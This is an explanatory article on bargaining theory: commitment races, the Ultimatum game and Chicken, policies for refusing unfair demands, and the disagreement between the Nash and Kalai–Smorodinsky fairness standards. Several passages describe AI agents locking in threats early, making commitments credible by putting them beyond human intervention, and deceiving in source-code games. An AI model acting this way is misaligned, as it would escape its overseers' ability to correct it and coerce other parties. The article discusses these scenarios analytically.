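# Whether refusing unfair demands leads to a race over fairness standards

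## Bargaining, commitment and the race to commit first

A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has bound itself to. The first to make a demand it cannot take back leaves the other to accept what remains or get nothing. If both make such demands at once, both may get nothing. Some writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence hope to remove the advantage of going first by having agents refuse unfair demands as a fixed policy. But this policy needs a standard of fairness, and different standards favour different parties. Writers disagree about whether each agent would then gain by locking in the standard that suits it best, which would restart the race over standards.

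### Bargaining problems

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) asked what two parties, such as an employer and a union, should each expect to get when they can collaborate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He measured what they get in utilities, which are higher for outcomes a person wants more. The utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so a chance p of A and otherwise B is worth p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B). If Ann puts a utility of 10 on a book and 0 on nothing, a coin toss for the book is worth 5 to her. Doubling all of Ann's numbers, or adding 3 to each, would not change the preferences they describe, so a 5 for Ann and a 5 for Bob do not show that the two are equally well off.

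A bargaining problem consists of the set of utility pairs that the parties could reach by agreement, together with the pair they get if they fail to agree. Economists call this second pair the disagreement point, though Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo. The zero point of each party's utility scale is arbitrary, so Nash could set the disagreement point at zero for both. He also assumed that the set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This holds because the parties can always agree to let a lottery choose between two deals. Finally, he assumed that the set is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge.

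Ann and Bob can share ten dollars if they agree on a split, and each values money at its face amount. (The numbers here and in the tables below are only illustrations.) The set of possible outcomes is a triangle containing every pair (x, y) with neither number below zero and x + y at most 10, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no available alternative gives one party more without giving the other less. Here the efficient deals are the ones that use up all ten dollars, so (4, 4) is inefficient because it leaves two dollars unshared. Nash assumed that rational bargainers never settle on an outcome when both could do better. That excludes (4, 4) but does not decide between (5, 5) and (9, 1), so he needed further assumptions to arrive at a single point. A rule that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem is called a bargaining solution,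 and there are several.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explains bargaining outcomes by the tactics each side uses. When a range of deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, each would accept less rather than walk away, and each knows this about the other. At least one side would therefore have been willing to retreat from any split in that range, so "there is no resting place." He argues that one side often settles the matter by giving up its own freedom to concede.

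### Two small games

A best response is the choice that maximizes an agent's payoff, given what the other agent does. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Nash proposed this equilibrium in 1951 as a general solution concept for games.

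In the Ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, claims part of a sum and leaves the rest to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 and the proposer may claim 9, 5 or 1. The responder's strategy is a rule for answering each possible claim. This table shows the payoffs under three such rules, with the proposer's payoff first.

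| | Responder accepts any share | Responder accepts 5 or more | Responder accepts only 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer claims 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer claims 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer claims 1 | 1, 9 | 1, 9 | 1, 9 |

There are three equilibria, down the diagonal, and all of them are efficient. Only the top one survives if the responder waits to hear the claim and then does whatever pays most at that moment. Faced with a claim of 9, it can have 1 or 0, and it takes the 1. The proposer can see that coming and claims 9. The other equilibria need a responder that would really turn money down. (People in experiments often do, when the offer is under about 30 per cent of the sum, so the best-responding agent is a simplification.)

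Suppose the responder can irrevocably commit to its rule before the proposer makes a claim, and the proposer knows this. If the responder commits to accepting only 9, just the last column of the table remains, and the proposer's best response is to claim 1. The responder now has the advantage, although the money and the rules of the game are the same. If it had committed to the middle column instead, the proposer's best response would have been to claim half. The idea of refusing unfair demands starts from this second commitment.

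Chicken is about a collision. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria in which one swerves and the other goes straight. In a third, each independently goes straight at random one time in ten. They then crash once in a hundred meetings and average −0.1 each, which is worse than if both swerved. Chicken also falls outside the case Nash treated in 1950, in which neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, because a driver who refuses to swerve affects the other without it.

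If Ann throws her steering wheel out of the window, the top row of the table disappears. Bob now chooses between −1 and −10, so he swerves.

### What a commitment needs in order to work

Getting rid of her steering wheel works for Ann only if Bob knows it is gone and believes she has no spare. He must also treat her going straight as fixed and choose his best response, and he must still have a wheel of his own.

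Schelling illustrated the same logic with a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than that. At $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000, so he has no reason to buy at that price, and he can prove it by showing the seller the contract. The seller can take the $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also noted that the seller can try to undo the commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, in which case bargaining resumes with the third party included.

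Binding oneself makes threats credible in the same way. Someone who would gain nothing by carrying out a threat may still gain from being unable to back down, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, separates commitments that one party can make alone from those that need the consent of several, such as legal contracts. It also separates unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. A threat is a conditional commitment that one party makes alone, and one-party commitments are the kind that lead to races.

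Schelling imagined a culture in which both sides can bind themselves absolutely by saying "cross my heart". There, whoever makes the first offer wins. He then supposed that the parties bargain by letter and that the oath takes effect on signature. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller's letter, sworn at $19,000, is already in the post, there is no sale, though both would have preferred one. A party who is known by the other to be unable to receive messages may therefore have an advantage, because news of a rival commitment cannot deter him from making his own.

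Absolute oaths are an extreme form of commitment. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a model on Schelling's idea. In it, players can commit only because conceding lowers their payoff, and bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Rival attempts at commitment therefore need not end in breakdown. The losses they cause depend on how firm the commitments are and on what each side knows when it makes them.

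### Kokotajlo's account of commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) described the general worry in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. His argument concerns "consequentialists", a term he uses much more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to history. Such an agent does not care whether its options are bad because someone maliciously made them so. Kokotajlo conceded that his definition was fuzzy.

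He argued that agents of this kind are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. They therefore give in to a credible threat even when the threatener created the danger just to extract a concession. Both traits come from disregarding the past, and together they give a large advantage to whoever makes the commitment that the other has to adapt to.

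Reputation reduces this problem in ordinary life. A child who cares only about consequences may still refuse to hand over lunch money if paying today means paying every day. But the stakes can be so high, or the reputational effects so weak, that yielding is still the better choice. Kokotajlo thought repeated dealing doesn't remove the problem either, and cited the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory. Roughly, when patient players interact repeatedly, almost any division can be an equilibrium if it leaves each player better off than the worst outcome the other could force on them. The players can then fight over which of many equilibria to settle on, and an early commitment can decide it.

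Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other side by then, not on the date. Kokotajlo described agents that learn about each other, each along its own timeline, and make choices as they go, adapting each choice to the commitments they have learned of by then. Suppose Ann binds herself on Monday and Bob, who has heard nothing, binds himself on Tuesday. Ann gains nothing from having been earlier. If instead Ann is still uncommitted on Monday and works out by studying Bob that he will bind himself on Tuesday, she is the one who must adapt. Learning about the other side is therefore a hazard for such an agent, much as reading the post was for Schelling's letter-writers.

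This also puts pressure on agents to spend less time thinking. Kokotajlo was especially concerned with "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning the details of their situation. He wrote that becoming updateless is like making a bundle of commitments at once, and that there are strong incentives to do it early. No real agent can work out every consequence of its policy beforehand, so it has to decide how long to reflect before binding itself. While it reflects, others may be drawing conclusions about it.

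In Chicken, both drivers may throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo feared something similar among artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with roughly human breadth of ability or more) that make commitments early in their existence and meet years later, for instance because they had settled on slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. One objection is that a clever agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. He replied that agents would weigh the value of further thought, but that their wish to influence others would make them commit sooner than would otherwise be best, and so with less understanding. He compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either pocketing most of a growing pot or passing it on. Both do better if the passing continues, but each is tempted to take the pot one turn before the other does.

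The Chicken table gives a rough sense of how strong the temptation to commit first is. Let p be the chance that Bob has bound himself, or will do so before he hears what Ann has done. If Ann throws out her wheel now, she gets 1 if Bob is still free to swerve and −10 if he is not, an average of 1 − 11p. If she waits and adapts, she gets −1 if Bob turns out to be committed and, say, 0 otherwise, an average of −p. Binding herself gives the higher average when p is below one in ten. With a milder crash, at −2, it does so when p is below one in two. A terrible enough crash therefore restrains the race, but the restraint is unstable, because if Ann knows that Bob is cautious, p is low, and a low p gives her a reason to commit against him.

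Kokotajlo offered no formal model and no data. He called the claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and closed by saying he was not certain the problem was a big one, although in a note added in September 2020 he ranked it among the most important things to be thinking about. His argument depends most on the assumption that powerful agents would be consequentialists in his sense, meaning that they do not care how their options came about. An agent that does care is less likely to give in to threats, so others gain less by threatening it.

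### How firmly software can bind itself

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, and Kokotajlo considered the objection that they would stay rare among machines. He answered partly that people are bad at binding themselves. The methods Schelling listed are indirect. Union officials stir up their members until the officials could not accept a low wage offer even if they wanted to, and a government sends negotiators whose position the legislature has fixed by law. Even then, he noted, neither side is quite sure how strong the commitment is. With an AGI, Kokotajlo wrote, one can "just alter the code". A policy of punishing a single offence for ever, which hardly anyone could keep up, might take a few lines of code. He added that some artificial bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones, and that reputation may matter less to them.

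Software may also be able to show its commitments. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. Players can then cooperate even in a game they play only once, by submitting programs that cooperate if the other program does. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) recounts that the early constructions were brittle because they required the two programs to match exactly. Later ones rely on a proof that the other program will reciprocate. The same paper reports that language-model agents have both cooperated and deceived in games of this type.

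A bargainer can also commit by delegating. Schelling noticed that an agent whose instructions nobody can change has a strong bargaining position. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends this point to AI agents, whose commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. This gives people a reason to hand decisions over to such agents. But if humans cannot intervene, they also cannot call off a mistaken commitment.

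Real systems fall short of this picture. Reading the other side's code helps little if parts of it are hidden or its owner can change it afterward, two problems raised in *Conditional Recall* (2025). Agents built on language models often lack the means to commit. *Empty Commitments* (2026) lists abilities that such an agent may or may not have besides its tools: acting after its turn in the conversation ends, scheduling later actions, remembering anything across sessions, and creating obligations for third parties. An agent without memory can announce that it will never accept less than half, but the promise won't bind it in the next session. Kokotajlo's argument applies to systems that can rewrite themselves, or whose makers fix their conduct for them, and how close an agent comes to that depends largely on what its operators have given it.

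## Policies that refuse unfair demands

In the Ultimatum game, a responder who commits to rejecting any offer under half gives the proposer a reason to offer half. Such a commitment is a fairness-conditioned policy, under which an agent accepts fair demands and refuses or penalises unfair ones. To apply it, the agent needs a fairness standard, which is a way to decide which divisions or demands are fair. The standard can be a bargaining solution or a rule of thumb such as equal shares.

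### Strict refusal

Ann and Bob are again splitting ten dollars. Bob proposes, Ann responds, and Ann thinks five each is fair. Under strict refusal, she rejects any split that gives Bob more than five.

Strict refusal does badly when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) pointed out in *Ultimatum Game* that if strict refusal were the rational policy, two agents whose estimates of the fair share were $5 and $4.99 would both get nothing.

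### Graduated acceptance

Yudkowsky suggested that the responder accept unfair offers some of the time. Let F be the share that Ann thinks fair for Bob, and let d be the larger amount he demands. If she accepts with probability p, he gets d with probability p and otherwise nothing, so he expects p·d. She wants the demand to earn him less than F, which means p·d < F, or

p < F/d.

Under graduated acceptance, Ann accepts with a probability p just below that limit. If Bob demands 6 from a pie of 10 and she thinks 5 is fair, she accepts just under five times in six. The table gives the limit for other demands, along with Ann's and Bob's resulting average payoffs. The last three columns show a cruder rule, where Ann accepts with a probability equal to the share she is offered.

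| Bob claims | Limit, 5/d | Bob | Ann | Cruder rule | Bob | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 40% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 30% | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 20% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both rules make 5 Bob's best claim, but Ann loses far more under the cruder one because she rejects even the fair claim of 5 half the time. If she changed that rule to always accept 5, she would still reject a claim of 6 60% of the time, when rejecting it about 17% of the time is enough to make it unprofitable. The limit F/d is the highest probability with which she can accept an unfair claim without making it profitable.

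Ann has to keep her probability of accepting slightly below the limit. If she accepts a claim of 6 with probability exactly 5/6, Bob averages the same as he would by claiming 5, so he loses nothing by asking for more, while Ann's average drops from 5 to 3.33. Yudkowsky's example is to accept a claim of d with probability (5/d)^1.01, which makes Bob's average 5·(5/d)^0.01. He then averages about 4.99 if he claims 6 and 4.97 if he claims 9, so he does slightly worse the more he claims.

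How big the margin should be depends on who else is responding. Yudkowsky supposed that Ann accepts a claim of 7 with probability 0.7, which gives Bob an expected 4.90, but that some responders, the "doves", accept it with probability 0.9, which gives him 6.30. If Bob can't tell them apart and more than one in fourteen responders is a dove, he does better by claiming 7 from everyone. By the same arithmetic, the much thinner margin above would fail if one responder in a hundred always said yes.

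In an experiment that Yudkowsky cites, people accepted an offer of 5 out of 10 in 96 per cent of cases, an offer of 4 in 79 per cent and an offer of 3 in 45 per cent. A proposer facing them would average 4.80, 4.74 and 3.15 respectively. Low offers therefore reduced the proposer's average, but people destroyed much more value than they needed to in order to discourage such offers, unless they were allowing for doves.

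### When refusal does not leave the other with zero

The limit F/d assumes that Bob gets nothing if Ann refuses. Often he gets something else. Call it L. He then expects p·d + (1 − p)·L, and holding that below F gives

p < (F − L)/(d − L).

In Chicken, from the table earlier, both drivers get 0 if both swerve, a natural candidate for the fair result. If Bob throws out his steering wheel, he gets 1 when Ann swerves and −10 when she doesn't. Here d is 1, F is 0 and L is −10, so Ann swerves just under ten times in eleven. Bob averages slightly less than 0 and would have done better to keep his wheel. Ann averages about −1.8, whereas she would have averaged −1 if she always swerved and −10 if she never did.

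Ann therefore needs to resist only rarely when carrying out the threat would be very bad for Bob. If a crash is worth −100, she can swerve 100 times in 101. As L gets close to F, the limit on how often she can give in approaches zero, so she has to refuse almost always. If Bob would do just as well by carrying out his threat as he would from the fair deal, no probability of refusal deters him, and it is doubtful that he is making a threat at all.

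### Accepting a worse deal for both sides

An agent offered an unfair deal can hold out for a different one that leaves the other side worse off too, instead of accepting some of the time. Yudkowsky proposed this in 2013 in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, using a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In his version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They play four rounds and can read each other's source code, so they can reach agreements without an outside enforcer.

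If both agents cooperate in all four rounds, the payoffs are (12, 12), and if both always defect, they are (8, 8). Suppose the first agent learns from the second's code that the second will defect once and cooperate three times, provided the first cooperates in all four rounds. That deal gives (9, 14), which is better for both than (8, 8). Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the first agent should refuse anyway, since otherwise every agent able to read its code would offer it this deal and never (12, 12).

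His new idea concerned an opponent who sincerely considers a different outcome fair, say (11, 13). If the first agent accepts (11, 13), others gain by skewing their notions of fairness. But the first agent can safely accept (10, 11), because the second agent gets 11 there instead of the 12 it would get at the first agent's fair point. From the second agent's side, the first gets 10 instead of the 11 it would get at (11, 13). Neither has rewarded the other for disagreeing, and both do better than at (8, 8). The principle is to accept a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would at the point you consider fair.

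In practice, each agent would list outcomes that start at its own fair point and get steadily worse for both, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), and would stop well before the no-deal outcome if the terms became too skewed. Yudkowsky added that the list must account for the other side's alternatives. Offering a buyer half as many paperclips at a lower price is no penalty if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller and end up with all the paperclips for less.

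Ann and Bob can do this with their ten dollars. Ann thinks (5, 5) is fair and Bob thinks (4, 6) is, with Ann's share first. For every dollar Ann gets below five, she insists that Bob get at least twenty cents less than the five she considers fair for him. Bob applies the same rule to Ann, using (4, 6) as his standard. The best deal that satisfies both is (3.75, 4.75), which wastes $1.50. If Bob changes his standard to (3, 7), the best deal becomes (2.50, 4.50), so he gets 25 cents less. If he adopts Ann's standard instead, he gets $5.

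### Each side gets what the other thinks fair for it

In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed dropping the penalty, so that each agent gets the share that the other thinks fair for it. If Ann thinks (5, 5) is fair and Bob thinks (4, 6) is, Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 5, which is better for both than (3.75, 4.75). Another commenter pointed out that when both agents use lists like Yudkowsky's, each does better if its own penalty is gentler, and the deal approaches Armstrong's as the penalties shrink towards zero.

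Under Armstrong's rule, an agent's standard affects only the other agent's share. If Bob hardens his view to (3, 7), he still gets 5, while Ann falls to 3, so a selfish Bob is indifferent. One commenter pointed out that an agent that breaks ties by hurting its opponent would always harden its view, and another that Bob could use this as a threat. Even a tiny penalty removes the tie. Yudkowsky's answer was that if a few agents in a population will accept a skewed standard, and holding one doesn't lower a bargainer's payoff against everybody else, each bargainer has a reason to adopt it. When two such bargainers meet, they waste a lot of value.

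A smaller penalty wastes less when two honest agents disagree, but a larger one gives better protection against agents looking for an opponent who will give in. Yudkowsky (2016) noted that he had proposed his scheme in response to Armstrong's earlier proof that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no reason to misreport their preferences. Yudkowsky gave up efficiency, but tried to give up as little as possible.

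### Nonexploited bargaining

Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, turned the 2013 idea into a formal procedure in the *Cooperative Oracles* series (2017). The series' post on nonexploited bargaining allows any finite number of players, each with a finite list of actions they may choose among at random. An outcome consists of the probabilities every player gives to their actions, and each player has a utility for every outcome.

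Each player also has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though these may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's fair set.

The procedure would be useless if the fair sets had no outcome in common, so Garrabrant restricts them. Whatever the others do, a player must have at least one response that leaves it unexploited. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who felt exploited unless the other cooperated would break this requirement, because it would have no such response when the other defects. If a player has several such responses, any random mixture of them must also count. The responses must also not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Formally, each player has a function with a closed graph that maps each outcome to a non-empty convex set of the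 player's own choices. Its fair set contains exactly those outcomes in which its choice belongs to the set the function assigns to that outcome.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to functions of this kind. Applying it to all the players' functions together guarantees at least one outcome that satisfies everyone at once. These outcomes form a compact set, so one can choose the best for player one, break any ties by choosing the best for player two, and so on. The final outcome is efficient within the mutually fair set.

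Garrabrant's second example shows how a penalty works in this setting. Two players cooperate with probabilities p and q, and their utilities are 2q − p and 2p − q. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. Each player, however, thinks it fair that it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always does, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For each unit by which it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. For the first player that means

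0.8 − (2p − q) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2q − p)),

which simplifies to p ≤ (40q + 23)/70. The second player's condition swaps p and q. The only efficient outcome that meets both is p = q = 23/30, where each gets about 0.77. With no penalty each would get 0.8, as in Armstrong's variant. Two agents who each wanted slightly more than an equal share have lost nearly a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them.

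The theorem shows that an outcome acceptable to everyone exists, but that outcome may be poor, or one of many. In another example, the second player always cooperates and considers any outcome fair if it cooperates. The first player objects only to getting less than the other. Every outcome in which the second player cooperates is then mutually fair and efficient, including the one where the first player always defects, and the procedure picks among them arbitrarily. A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series adds a bystander who cannot act and whose utility is the negative of the other two players' sum. Since any combined gain to the players is a loss to the bystander, every outcome becomes efficient, and the procedure permits mutual defection between players who would otherwise cooperate fully. The post introduces a more elaborate notion of efficiency to handle such cases.

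### What the policies guarantee

Against graduated acceptance, Bob can't expect more than F whatever he does, even if he has a locked-in policy, meaning one that won't change in response to what Ann has committed to. But Ann gets her own fair share only if Bob adapts to her policy. If he has bound himself to claim 9, she gets 0.56 on average. Her policy works by influencing Bob's claim, so it can't change a claim he committed to before he knew about it.

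A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that applies the rule to ordinary life, objected by imagining a proposer who offers a fifth of the money, says he chose his claim before learning whom he would face, and leaves the responder to roll dice on whether to accept. Refusing would then cost the responder money and influence no one present.

The argument for randomizing even when the other side looks committed is that an agent that drops its policy in such cases gives everyone a reason to look committed. Against such an agent, Bob would earn 9 by committing and 5 by staying flexible. Yudkowsky (2016) applied this to a proposer who meets a robot programmed to reject anything under 9. The proposer should offer it 9 at most 55 per cent of the time, which keeps the robot's average below 5. He made an exception for things that nobody designed to extract concessions. For example, a farmer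 should not refuse a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

Like any commitment, the policy works only if Bob knows of it and believes it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* is a first-hand account by an employee who told his boss before a performance review that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, with 90 per cent probability after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent if he was put on an improvement plan. He got the average rating, rolled a ten-sided die out of his boss's sight and stayed. He had offered to fix a random seed beforehand that the company could check, but the company thought that unnecessary. An opponent with more at stake might want such a check, because someone who refuses one time in six usually acts the same as someone who never refuses.

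Ann must also be able to see what Bob demands, which is easy when they are splitting ten dollars on a table but harder when he claims resources out of her sight. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder who observes claims only imperfectly. Conflict then happens with positive probability even though each side knows the other's preferences perfectly, and noisier observation predicts more conflict. When the two meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant sees the same signal she does, but deterrence may be impossible if only she sees it.

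The arithmetic does not determine F. If Ann decided that Bob's fair share was 2, she could accept a claim of d with probability just under 2/d, and a best-responding Bob would claim 2. Yudkowsky acknowledged that when proposer and responder both try to bind themselves in this way, neither has an obvious way to commit first. He defined "fair" by example and wrote that nobody had derived a formal solution. This gap gives rise to the objection that agents would race to lock in the standard itself. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni also expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he finds the specific arguments he examines for expecting this overconfident.

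### Deals lost to honest disagreement

Even without a race, the policies waste money when standards differ. The next table compares them in the same dispute, where Ann thinks (5, 5) is fair and Bob thinks (4, 6) is fair.

| Policy | Ann | Bob | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict refusal on both sides | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Graduated acceptance of Bob's claim of 6 | 3.33 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Worse deals for both, with a twenty-cent penalty | 3.75 | 4.75 | 1.50 |
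| Each gets what the other thinks fair for it | 4 | 5 | 1 |

With graduated acceptance, the loss grows with the size of the disagreement. About 2 per cent of deals fail if Bob sincerely believes that 5.10 is fair, rising to 44 per cent if he believes that 9 is. Where failure means a strike or a war, even a small failure rate may be hard to accept, and Ann can't avoid these failures by excusing sincere opponents unless she can tell who is sincere.

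### Repeated offers

The rule F/d also assumes that a refused proposer cannot try again. Suppose Ann judges each offer separately and Bob opens by claiming 9. She accepts with probability just under 5/9, which is worth about 5 to him. If she refuses, he claims 5 and she accepts, which adds about 4/9 of 5. He averages about 7.2 and she averages about 2.8. He can raise his average to about 8.3 by lowering his claim one dollar at a time, from 9 to 5, until she accepts. They always reach a deal, so no money is lost, but Ann never gets more than her fair share and usually gets less.

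The problem is that refusal still leaves Bob with 5 when he can come back with an acceptable claim of 5. L then equals F in the formula, so Ann's limit for accepting an unfair claim is zero. She should reject every unfair offer except the last and use the dice only for that one, which requires her to recognise it. Bob can say that an offer is final, but unless he can bind himself to walk away, he can still make another.

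Alternatively, she can end the talks herself, so that after a refusal she won't deal with Bob again, even on fair terms. That makes L zero and restores the original rule, but she loses trades that both would want. Bob may return because the other buyer he was counting on fell through, or because he or she has learned something new about what the goods are worth. She could instead reopen talks some of the time. If a refused Bob has a 50 per cent chance of getting a fair deal later, L is 2.5, and her limit for accepting a claim of 9 falls from 56 to 38 per cent. For a claim of 6, which is more likely to be an honest mistake, it falls from 83 to 71 per cent.

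## Why reasonable standards of fairness disagree

The policies that refuse unfair demands start from a number F, the share that one side thinks is fair for the other. Yudkowsky left open how to derive F. Economists have proposed several rules for doing so, and each follows from principles that sound reasonable, but the rules can divide the same pie differently.

### Three ways to divide a hundred units

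Suppose A and B can divide 100 hours on a shared computer, and both get nothing if they disagree. A gains 1 from every hour. B has only 50 hours of work to run, so B gains 1 from each hour up to 50 and nothing from any hour beyond that. A can therefore gain at most 100, and B at most 50.

Let a and b be what the two sides gain over the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes a × b. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, with that fraction as large as possible. Here that means a/100 = b/50. The equal-gain solution sets a = b, with both gains as large as possible.

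| Units for A | Units for B | B's gain | Product | A's gain, as share of its best | B's gain, as share of its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 2,000 | 40% | 100% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 50% | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 2,400 | 60% | 80% |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 67% | 67% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 1,600 | 80% | 40% |

The Nash solution gives each side 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3. The equal-gain solution also gives each side 50, but only because of the scale the example uses to measure B's gains.

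Each side can defend the rule that favors it on general grounds. B can point out that a 50/50 split gives both sides the same number of units and the same gain. A can answer that this deal gives B everything it could want but gives A only half of what A could want. Their solutions are 16.7 units apart, and if each side refuses anything short of its own, both get nothing.

### The axiom that separates Nash from Kalai–Smorodinsky

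Nash derived his solution from four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule always picks an efficient deal.
- Symmetry: if the set of possible payoffs looks the same with the parties swapped, both gain the same.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which deal the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals drop out but the one that the rule picked remains, and the disagreement point stays where it was, the rule still picks it.

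Nash proved that only one rule meets all four axioms, and the 100-unit example shows roughly why. If B could use all 100 units, the problem would be symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry would require 50 each. If B can use only 50, B can no longer gain more than that, but the 50/50 deal is still available, so the fourth axiom keeps it. Nash's general proof works the same way. He rescales the utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each side 1. Because the set of payoffs is convex, every other deal lies inside a larger symmetric problem whose answer is also (1, 1), and the fourth axiom lets him remove the extra deals without changing that answer.

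Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the first three axioms and replaced the fourth with monotonicity. Suppose that, for every amount A might get, B can now get at least as much as before, while the most A could gain stays the same. Monotonicity requires that B not end up with less.

The Nash solution can leave a party worse off when its options improve. Suppose an outsider promises B compensation worth 0.9 for every unit that A takes beyond 50. At 50/50 the product of their gains is still 2,500. If A takes everything, A gains 100, B gains 45 in compensation, and the product is 4,500, the highest available, so the Nash solution selects that deal. B gets 5 less than before the offer, even though the offer improved its payoff at every split that favours A. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, B's gain rises from 33.3 to 45.8.

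Monotonicity also fixes the Kalai–Smorodinsky answer in the original example. Suppose the only possible deals, in units for A and B, were 100/0, 0/50 and 66.7/33.3, and that the parties could also choose among them by lottery or throw units away. As percentages of the most each side could get, these deals are (100, 0), (0, 100) and (67, 67). The problem is then symmetric, so the axioms require (67, 67). Restoring the other deals widens each side's options without changing the most it could get, so by monotonicity neither side may fall below 67 per cent. Only the 66.7/33.3 split gives both sides that much.

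Only Nash's solution meets his four axioms, and it violates monotonicity, so no rule can meet all five. Choosing between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions therefore means giving up either monotonicity or independence. The case for independence is that it seems odd for deals nobody would have chosen to affect the result. B can object to losing 16.7 units because it can no longer use a 51st unit that it was never going to get. A can reply that the lost deals did matter, because they showed how much B stood to gain, and that B's claim is weaker now that 50 units would satisfy it. A weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that it depends on the most each side could gain, even when that side has no real prospect of gaining so much. A's share rests on a best possible gain of 100, which A would get only in a deal that left B with nothing, and neither side expects that deal.

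### Comparing one party's gains with another's

Doubling all of B's utilities doesn't change B's preferences. It doubles the Nash product for every deal, so the same deal still has the largest product. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, B's gain and B's best possible gain both double, so B's gain is still the same fraction of the best possible one. The equal-gain solution changes, because gains that were equal before the doubling no longer are.

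| B's gain per unit, up to 50 units | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal-gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 50 / 50 |
| 2 | 50 / 50 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 66.7 / 33.3 |
| 4 | 50 / 50 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 80 / 20 |

If B's scale is doubled, 33.3 units give B a gain of 66.7, the same as A gets from 66.7 units. The equal-gain solution therefore matches B's favourite on one scale and A's on another. If B's scale is halved instead, B can gain at most 25, so exact equality limits A to 25 as well and a quarter of the units are wasted. Most people would let A take those units too, which makes the split 50/50 but the gains unequal.

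However, the rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity than Kalai–Smorodinsky does, because adding new deals of any kind never makes either side worse off. But using it requires a reason to think that 1 for A and 1 for B are gains of the same size. If both sides are firms that care only about money, they can measure gains in dollars. Otherwise someone has to choose a scale for comparing gains, and B can get more units by claiming to enjoy each one less.

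### Everyday principles

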